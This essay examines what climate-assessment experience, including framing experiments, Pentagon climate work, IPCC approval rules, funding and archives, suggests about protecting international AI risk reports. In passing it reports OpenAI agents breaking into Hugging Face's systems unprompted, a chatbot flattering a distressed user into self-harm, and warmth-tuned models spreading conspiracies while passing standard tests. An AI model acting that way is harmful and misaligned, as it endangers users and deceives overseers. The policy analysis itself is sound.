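In December 2010 researchers randomly gave 1,127 Americans one of three news articles, which presented climate change as an environmental, public health or national security issue. Participants clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry. The health article produced the most hope. The security article produced the most anger among people who doubted or dismissed climate change, a group that leaned conservative. One of the sentences that angered them most was about the Pentagon considering global warming a "key issue". The researchers suggested that these readers may have felt someone was using a value they cared about to sell a cause they rejected. But the study measured feelings about sentences, and people can be annoyed by an article without changing their minds about a policy.

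Side benefits looked more promising at first. Bain, Milfont and colleagues (2015), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, asked people in 24 countries, most of them students, what their society would be like if it acted on climate change. People who expected economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act. These links were about as strong as the link between willingness to act and believing that climate change was important, and they also held among people who doubted that climate change was real. Expecting less pollution and disease, which campaigners often mention, had the weakest link overall. But this was a survey, and people may have expected good results because they already wanted to act.

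In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) gave Americans a justification for climate policy based on reducing climate risk, economic gains, stronger communities or better health. They kept some of the wording close to an earlier experiment by Bain's team. Support hardly differed between the groups. Bernauer and McGrath thought people had already heard so many competing claims about climate that one more paragraph changed little, and they advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification. Another team tested four frames, including security and health, alongside a message denying human-caused climate change. The frames had little or no effect, while the denial message reduced belief in climate change, especially among conservatives.

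Who delivers the message might matter more than how it is framed. In *A call to arms for climate change* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021), people read an opinion article by a soldier or a climate scientist, about either security or the environment. Among the most conservative readers, an estimated 38% accepted that people cause climate change after reading the soldier's article on security, compared with 16% of those who read about baseball. Their support for climate policies didn't change. But *Do Source cues or frames matter* (Payne, Gainous and Merry, 2021) found that attributing a message to the US military generally weakened belief in human-caused warming among both parties. *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy* (Singh and Swanson, 2017) tested several frames, including one credited to the Defense Department. None had a clear overall effect,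 and some led Republicans to rate climate policy as less important.

Published experiments probably make framing look more powerful than it is. Fesenfeld, Beiser-McGrath and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic mapping of climate and environmental framing experiments*, examined 121 of them and found that 92% reported a statistically significant main effect. Of the 63 researchers who answered their survey, 50 had found non-significant effects, but only 24 had published them, usually alongside significant ones. In a re-analysis of ten studies, differences between the parties often failed to hold up. Thomas Bernauer also worked on this paper, so he was partly defending his own earlier result, but the survey respondents had published framing experiments themselves.

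Two much larger experiments from 2026 give a better idea of the size of the effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel et al., 2026) tested ten messages, following a plan that a journal had accepted before the study began. Six of them changed several attitudes slightly, with little difference between the parties. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 messages, including one about co-benefits and one about health, but others did best. The message with the most consistent effects told people that acting together works and feels good.

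| Study | Participants | What it compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain and colleagues | 6,196 people in 24 countries | Expected side benefits (a survey) | Linked to willingness to act, but cause unknown |
| Bernauer and McGrath | 1,664 Americans | Climate risk, economy, community, health | No significant effect |
| Singh and Swanson | 1,053 Americans | Security, human rights, environment | No clear overall effect |
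| Motta and colleagues | 1,702 Americans | Soldier or scientist, security or environment | Belief up 22 points among the most conservative |
| Voelkel et al. | 13,544 Americans | The ten most-cited messages | Attitudes up 1 to 4 points, donations unchanged |
| Goldwert and colleagues | 31,324 Americans | 17 messages | Public advocacy up by as much as 10 points |

Goldwert and colleagues found that a patriotic message, which presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life, did best at getting people to write to their representatives. Of those who saw no message, 41% wrote a letter, and the reported effect implies about 47% among those who read the patriotic one. This result may matter more to an assessment than the averages do, because legislators can protect a budget, so a message that produces letters could help even if it hardly changes opinion. But the letters were about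 climate change in general, and nobody asked participants whether the government should keep paying for a report.

### Eighteen years as a "threat multiplier"

American defence planning is a better test of whether the way a risk is framed protects the work itself. In April 2007 a board of 11 retired generals and admirals, convened by the research organisation CNA, called climate change a "threat multiplier". They meant that drought and flooding would make existing troubles, such as hunger and weak government, more likely to end in conflict. Early the next year, a new law required the Pentagon to plan for the effects of climate change.

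Linking climate change to security brought money and data. For 2023 the Pentagon asked Congress for about $3 billion for climate-related work, most of it to make bases more resilient. Intelligence agencies had been sharing data since the 1990s through the MEDEA programme, in which scientists with security clearances studied secret satellite images and submarine records of the Arctic. These scientists persuaded the government to release some of the material, including detailed pictures of sea ice, which other scientists could then use.

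Opponents still opposed climate work when it was presented as a security matter. Within weeks of the CIA opening a climate centre in 2009, a Republican senator tried to block its funding, and the agency closed it three years later. In May 2014 the House of Representatives voted 231 to 192 to stop the Pentagon from spending money to act on the National Climate Assessment or the IPCC's latest report, though the measure did not become law.

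Presenting climate change as a security threat did help during Trump's first term. In one section of a 2017 defence bill, a Republican Congress called climate change "a direct threat" to national security and asked which bases were most at risk. Forty-six House Republicans had earlier voted to keep that section, and Trump signed the bill. As Motta and colleagues recount, the Defense Department then reported that more than half of its most essential bases were vulnerable. The naval base at Norfolk, Virginia, was already flooding about ten times a year.

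During the same term, officials limited what government documents said about climate change. The Washington Post found that a draft Pentagon survey of bases used the phrase "climate change" 23 times, but the final version used it only once. In June 2019 the White House refused to approve written testimony on climate and security by Rod Schoonover, a State Department intelligence analyst, because the science in the testimony did not match the administration's position. Schoonover spoke to the House intelligence committee anyway and resigned soon afterwards.

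In March 2025 the Pentagon cancelled 91 research studies, including some on the effects of climate change, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department "does not do climate change crap". That month the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment omitted climate change, which it had covered for more than a decade. Hegseth also told officials to remove climate change from their mission statements, but he let them keep making bases more resilient and assessing how weather affects operations.

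The armed forces therefore kept the part of the work they needed themselves. A commander needs a pier to stay above water whatever is causing the sea to rise. The cancelled research and the pages missing from the threat assessment were closer to a risk assessment, because they dealt with how climate change would affect the world and how certain those effects were. Presenting climate change as a security threat did win Republican votes in 2017, when a plainer appeal might have failed. But once the administration targeted the subject itself, the security work lasted no longer than the scientific work. The Pentagon made its cuts a month before the government dismissed the people writing the National Climate Assessment.

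Presenting climate change as a health risk did not protect research on it either. ProPublica reported in March 2025 that the National Institutes of Health would stop funding new research on the health effects of climate change.

### What AI assessors could gain from a security frame

Framing might work better for AI than for climate. Bernauer and McGrath expected framing to have the most effect on people who know little about a subject or have no firm view of it, and many people still have no firm view of AI policy. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in their experiments that headlines can change how much people worry about an AI catastrophe, but they did not compare a security frame with a safety frame.

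*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers indirect evidence. People in seven countries chose between hypothetical sets of rules for AI, and on average they preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing, so describing AI as a military matter may not make people want their country to act alone. But these averages cover all seven countries, and most Republican voters in the United States want their country to regulate AI independently.

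Researchers could test this directly by describing one finding in two ways. Half the participants would read that AI can help terrorists make a pathogen, and the other half would read that a company's safeguards failed to stop its model from giving dangerous instructions. All participants would then be asked whether their government should pay for a yearly report on such risks. Their answers would measure support for an assessment, which the climate experiments did not measure.

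The security frame already prevails among American officials. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described the administration's policy in June as focused on cybersecurity and national security, leaving aside broader AI safety. Conservative institutions outside government also support this frame. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* calls releases of new models "national security events" and warns that AI could speed up the creation of new biological weapons. Such readers might ignore a report that covered these weapons under "AI safety" but read one that called them a security threat.

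The security frame can also bring access to evidence. Lawfare described plans for an executive order that would help AI companies share more information with the government's cybersecurity programmes. Trump had revoked his predecessor's testing requirements on his first day back in office, but his officials changed their approach after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding ways to break into software. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from about 50 companies to about 120.

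It is hard to say how much the security framing contributed to the officials' response. They were reacting to something the model could do, and might have reacted the same way if everyone had called it a safety problem. Their response was also limited. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says the administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models before settling for a much weaker order. A security remit also does not guarantee funding, as the American testing centre's small budget shows.

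### What the frame would cost them

Security agencies restrict access to information, which makes assessments harder to produce and check. MEDEA's scientists could read the secret records, but other scientists could not check their work until the government released the data. An international panel would have even more trouble, because no single government can give security clearances to experts from dozens of countries. Convincingly describing a finding as a security threat also strengthens the case for keeping the evidence secret. Fears of misuse have already halted most of the American testing centre's publications.

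Presenting a risk as a security threat also implies that there is an enemy. Nobody sent the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems, so an assessor has to ask why they attacked at all, whereas a security investigator would have wanted to know who sent them and how they got in. Calling the episode a cyber-attack is accurate but leaves out what made it unusual. The security framing fits even less well for some other dangers that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot that flatters a distressed user into harming himself or a hospital system that recommends the wrong dose.

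Cyber-attacks and biological weapons are security threats, so an assessment can describe them that way without distorting its findings. It becomes a problem if the assessment gives less space to accidents because they don't fit that description.

Presenting a risk as a security threat can also increase rivalry between countries. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. In a preface quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Trump called winning it a "national security imperative". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that this way of thinking lets the administration oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. If an assessor warns that models can now break into well-defended networks, an official focused on the race may respond by trying to build the next model sooner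 instead of being more cautious.

The same thinking can exclude the people who write the reports. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the decision chaotic. Bengio is Canadian, and the two international assessments have authors from dozens of countries. Most of these authors could not check a claim about a model that only Americans may use. China might also hesitate to nominate an adviser to a report that treated Chinese AI mainly as a threat.

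### Opportunities beside risks

The Delhi summit and the UN panel took nearly the opposite approach and presented AI's possible benefits alongside its possible harms. This resembles the co-benefit argument from climate policy, except that the benefits come from the technology rather than from reducing its risks. Burning less coal makes the air cleaner, which gives people who doubt climate change a reason to support the policy anyway. Faster drug discovery comes from using AI, so it gives governments a reason to use the technology but no reason to test it first.

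AI safety measures have side benefits. Fixing software flaws that an AI agent could exploit also keeps out human criminals. Hospitals that detect outbreaks sooner are better prepared for both ordinary influenza and an engineered virus. An official who thinks AI takeover is a hoax could support both measures, and an assessment can describe their benefits without recommending them.

Governments have to weigh AI's opportunities, which is a separate reason for a report to cover them. A health minister deciding whether to let an AI system read X-rays needs to know how many tumours it would catch as well as how many it would miss. If a report covers only the risks, the minister has to learn about the benefits from the company selling the system. Governments that want help acquiring AI also have more reason to read a report that covers its uses.

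Covering AI's benefits, such as higher crop yields, leaves less space in a short annual report for risks such as loss of control. It may also make the report less clear, because giving benefits and risks equal space can suggest that the evidence for each is equally good. Companies can demonstrate useful products to customers today, while the gravest risks concern systems that nobody has built yet.

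The broader mandate also failed to win over the United States, which voted against the panel's members even though their instructions put opportunities first. The United States did sign the Delhi declaration, but that was undemanding. The panel's majority in the General Assembly offers more support for the approach, though many of those governments may only have wanted a UN body in which they had a say.

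Stressing both a risk's importance and the side benefits of addressing it may weaken both messages. Bain and colleagues cite research suggesting that, at least among American conservatives, stressing the importance of climate change and stressing the co-benefits of addressing it may counteract each other. It is unknown whether this happens with AI, but the UN panel could test it at little expense. It could show officials two versions of the same summary, one with the opportunities and one without, and ask them a month later what they remembered about the risks.

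## Which protections used in climate assessment would work for AI?

Neutrality, careful wording and reframing did little to stop hostile governments from attacking climate assessments. Funding from several countries, authors whom no single government could dismiss, and copies stored outside official websites helped more. Whether these protections would work for AI depends on how closely AI resembles climate as a subject.

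### Four differences

AI changes much faster. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would more than triple in a year and grow over a thousandfold in a six-year IPCC cycle. The trend is unlikely to hold that long, but a report can become outdated much sooner. According to the panel, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

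Companies also hold much of the evidence. Private firms developed 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the UN panel. A climate scientist who doubts a temperature series can usually download the readings and reanalyse them, but checking a company's account of how it trained a model would require training another one. Bengio and colleagues say that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if current growth continues.

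The leading AI firms are in the United States and China. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Most governments can measure their own rainfall, but few have jurisdiction over a frontier AI company. A large majority in the General Assembly can keep a panel running but may still be unable to get it test results from American or Chinese companies.

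AI has no equivalent of climate physics or the long temperature record. Physicists have known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, and thermometer-based estimates of global temperature go back to about 1850. AI developers can't always predict how a new model will behave, and their tests can miss important problems. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, yet their scores on standard tests barely differed from those of more reliable models.

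### Government approval

The IPCC is a popular model for new scientific panels. *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025) describes its influence on the biodiversity panel and on negotiations for a panel on chemicals and waste. But the IPCC's most distinctive practice, having governments approve its summaries line by line, would suit AI risk assessments badly.

Government approval takes too long for an annual report. It would also let the United States and China, which have the most valuable AI companies to protect, object to any sentence. IPCC authors can resist a bad amendment by showing that the underlying chapters contradict it. Authors writing about loss of control would often have weaker grounds for refusing because the evidence is thinner. Pouget and colleagues thought political interests were especially likely to dilute findings that required authors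 to judge the probability of future scenarios.

They nevertheless wanted government approval for part of the work. In their 2024 proposal, the UN would produce broad reports over several years with governments closely involved, and independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrower annual report on advanced AI. They argued that no single process could be fast, inclusive and technically deep all at once.

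Governments adopted only half of this plan. The UN panel covers a broad range of subjects, but scientists control its text and it reports every year. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on risk and lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The panel's plain warning about catastrophic outcomes suggests this dilution has not happened so far. The concern about legitimacy is harder to dismiss, because no government has had to defend any of the report as its own.

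Governments could have a smaller role in AI assessments. In the biodiversity panel, governments help decide what each assessment will cover. In the UN's committee on atomic radiation, set up in 1955, they supply data and comment on drafts but do not approve them. An AI panel could let governments propose questions in advance and leave the answers to the scientists. The panel should also be free to add its own questions. Otherwise, governments could keep out an awkward subject without having to dispute any evidence.

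Even governments closely involved in an assessment might not support its findings. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) describes an international assessment of agriculture that more than 400 experts worked on between 2005 and 2008. It criticised industrial farming, and the United States, Canada and Australia, all large agricultural exporters, rejected it. A government with a large AI industry has a similar reason to reject findings that might lead to restrictions on that industry.

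Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes leaving governents out of this stage. Bommasani, who helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report, argues that nobody currently has the job of forming consensus among researchers, and that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should take it on. Governments have no seats at a conference, so none could withdraw. But many attendees work for AI companies, and a minister could easily ignore an agreement reached there.

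### Money, law and authors

Having several funders would protect an AI assessment much as it protected the IPCC, though how the money is raised also matters. Velasco and colleagues compare the radiation committee, which has a stable but limited share of the UN's regular budget, with the biodiversity panel, whose trust fund requires constant fundraising. A place in the regular budget would free the AI panel from depending on three governments and a private fund, but it would still depend partly on the United States, which has the largest assessed share of that budget.

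AI assessors also face a temptation the IPCC mostly avoided, because their richest potential donors are the companies whose products they assess. These companies can offer computing power and staff as well as cash, but pooled government money is safer. A second government employing part of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat would help more than another small grant, since most of the secretariat's staff work for the British government.

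A legal duty to report is less useful internationally. The General Assembly requires an annual report from its panel, but no court could order the panel to deliver one. A national court can enforce a deadline, as an American judge did for the National Climate Assessment in 2007, but judges are much worse placed to decide whether a summary is honest. A law requiring a national testing institute to publish its results and test conditions by a set date would therefore be easier to enforce than one requiring a good assessment. The law would need an exception for details that could help an attacker, and the exception would have to be narrow so that officials couldn't cite security to withhold everything.

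American climate scientists reached the IPCC through universities after their government stopped nominating authors. The UN's AI panel doesn't need this workaround because scientists applied directly, from more than 140 countries. But all 40 terms end on the same day in February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, which leaves the panel vulnerable because its whole membership could change at once. António Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor will draw up the next list. Staggered terms would keep some experienced members in place and make it harder for anyone to reshape the panel in a single round of appointments.

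Academies could help the International AI Safety Report more directly. Governments nominate its advisers, who need not be officials. The UK government's July 2025 list included a computer science professor from São Paulo. If the rules changed to allow it, the US National Academies could nominate someone for the empty American seat. That person could comment on drafts and explain American research, but probably couldn't persuade the Commerce Department to read the finished report.

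### Dates and archives

A fixed publication date makes a missing report easy to notice. AI reports have to come out at short intervals, and their dates should not depend on a political meeting. The UN panel's next annual report is tied to the Global Dialogue's session in May 2027, and that session may be the last. The International AI Safety Report has followed the summits' schedule. A date written into each body's own rules would still apply if a meeting were cancelled.

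Shorter briefs can cover events between annual reports, but most have no deadline. If a government or company persuaded the panel to drop one, outsiders might never know. The panel has named some subjects it plans to cover, including child safety and the environment. Adding a target date to each would let readers see when a brief is late.

Finished reports are easy to preserve, but the evidence behind them is harder to keep. The International AI Safety Report has an open licence, and the UN panel's copyright notice restricts only commercial copying. Climate scientists can still use a temperature reading from 1990, but AI researchers cannot repeat a test on a model that its developer has withdrawn. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide for 18 days. During that time, researchers who relied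 on public access could not check earlier findings about either model.

Archivists could not post everything online, because researchers increasingly keep test questions private. If the answers appear in a model's training data, the model may memorise them. A university or national library could instead keep the questions, the model's responses and the exact test settings private until the test was obsolete, then release them. For models whose weights anyone can download, the library could also store the model itself. A copy in a second country would preserve the records if the first country's government ordered the library to delete them.

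### Two reports, one chair

Having more than one assessment is an obvious protection, but how much it helps depends on what the assessments have in common. Suppose that each of two reports has a 20% chance of being disabled over some period. The chance of losing both is:

20% × the chance that the second fails if the first has failed

If each report has a 20% chance of failing and the risks are independent, both fail 4% of the time. If whatever disables one always disables the other, both fail 20% of the time, so the second report adds no protection.

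Most real cases lie in between. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance of an event that disables both reports, such as companies refusing to share evidence, and that separate problems raise each report's total risk to 20%. The chance of losing both is then about 11%, nearly three times as high as if the risks were independent. A second report therefore protects less when the two depend on the same things.

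| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Bengio, as Chair | Bengio and Ressa, as co-chairs |
| Authority | British commission, backed by other governments | General Assembly resolution |
| Main support | Britain and Mila | Germany, Japan, Spain, a private fund and UN staff |
| Company evidence | Published or volunteered | Published or volunteered |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and wider effects of AI |

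The bodies also share people below their top leadership. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Balaraman Ravindran, another UN panel member, was India's nominee to the first report's advisory panel, according to TechRound. Lucia Velasco helped write the 2026 report and by December 2025 was head of AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates that secretariat, was an adviser to the first report.

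Some of this overlap is useful. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing advisers, experts or staff so that each report could benefit from the other's work. They also warned that if the two bodies were too closely tied, one's troubles would spread to the other. Sharing Bengio carries the most risk, because an illness, a scandal or a successful campaign against him would affect both. Appointing a different chair for the International AI Safety Report would reduce that risk, but the report would lose the benefit of his reputation and experience.

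The two reports also share evidence. The UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report on several points, including the weakness of current governance, and both use data from the research group Epoch AI and Stanford University's AI Index. Participants in the private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw the two reports converging on the same risks. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams using separate data, because an error in a common source could appear in both reports.

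The two reports' funding and legal authority are much better separated. A British budget cut would not close the UN panel, and a hostile vote in the General Assembly would not stop Bengio's writers. But neither report could fully replace the other. A backup has to repeat some of the other report's work, and the International AI Safety Report narrowed its subject partly to avoid repeating the UN panel's. If the panel closed, neither body would cover AI's environmental effects.

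With two reports, a hostile government can also quote whichever is milder, but relying on a single report is worse. Salvaggio warned that the UN panel's account could become the only frame of reference for countries without AI research of their own. A second report gives their officials something to compare it with.

### Evidence that companies hold

None of these protections would let assessors see test results that a company wants to keep private. Climate scientists could often work around corporate secrecy. Exxon had good internal projections of global warming, for example, but outside scientists reached similar conclusions from public measurements and physics. Nobody outside an AI company can do the same for a model it has not released. Even for released models, some methods of checking whether a model is being honest require access to its internal workings.

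The UN panel says government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, despite some legal disclosure requirements. Pouget and colleagues proposed a trusted intermediary to collect this information and remove sensitive details. For example, a company might find that an unreleased model can help a novice with part of a dangerous biological procedure. The intermediary could check the records and, without revealing the procedure, tell assessors how many trials the company ran, how often the model helped and whether its safeguards were on.

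One participant in Pouget and colleagues' 2024 workshop reported meaningful interest from industry. But under a voluntary scheme, companies would submit the results they were happiest to share. Pouget and colleagues mention two ways to encourage accurate reporting. One is a legal requirement to report. The other is "safe harbor" rules, which protect a company from some penalties if it discloses problems honestly. Safe harbor rules matter because a company that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to look for problems.

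The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a more ambitious plan. A US federal clearinghouse would accredit outside auditors, pay them from fees that companies chose to contribute, and decide which auditor examined which company. This would remove a conflict of interest, since auditors who hope to be hired again may go easy on the client. Government institutes already test some models, so the proposal overstates the problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or vendors they select. But those institutes also depend on companies granting access voluntarily.

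The clearinghouse's biggest weakness is its location, because the government that stopped its own testing centre from publishing most of its findings could also pressure the clearinghouse. The proposal acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. International assessors would need a guarantee that auditors could publish their main results, or send them abroad in a form that kept dangerous details confidential.

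Legal reporting requirements depend less on goodwill. California's SB 53 requires reporting on four categories of risk, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market, including American companies, to report serious incidents, though it has delayed its rules for such systems by 16 months. These laws could help international assessments more if they also let regulators share confidential reports with the two panels under agreed limits.

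Researchers can also get around company secrecy by testing downloadable models, which they can do without asking companies for continued access. These tests cannot replace evidence about the closed models that companies use internally, some of which are more capable than anything the public can use.

Assessors could make the missing evidence more visible without new laws. Before each edition, they could send every leading developer the same short list of questions about dangerous capabilities, test conditions and incidents, then print which companies answered. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already review drafts of the International AI Safety Report, so its writers know whom to ask. A company could still refuse, but officials reading the report would see the refusal beside its rivals' answers.
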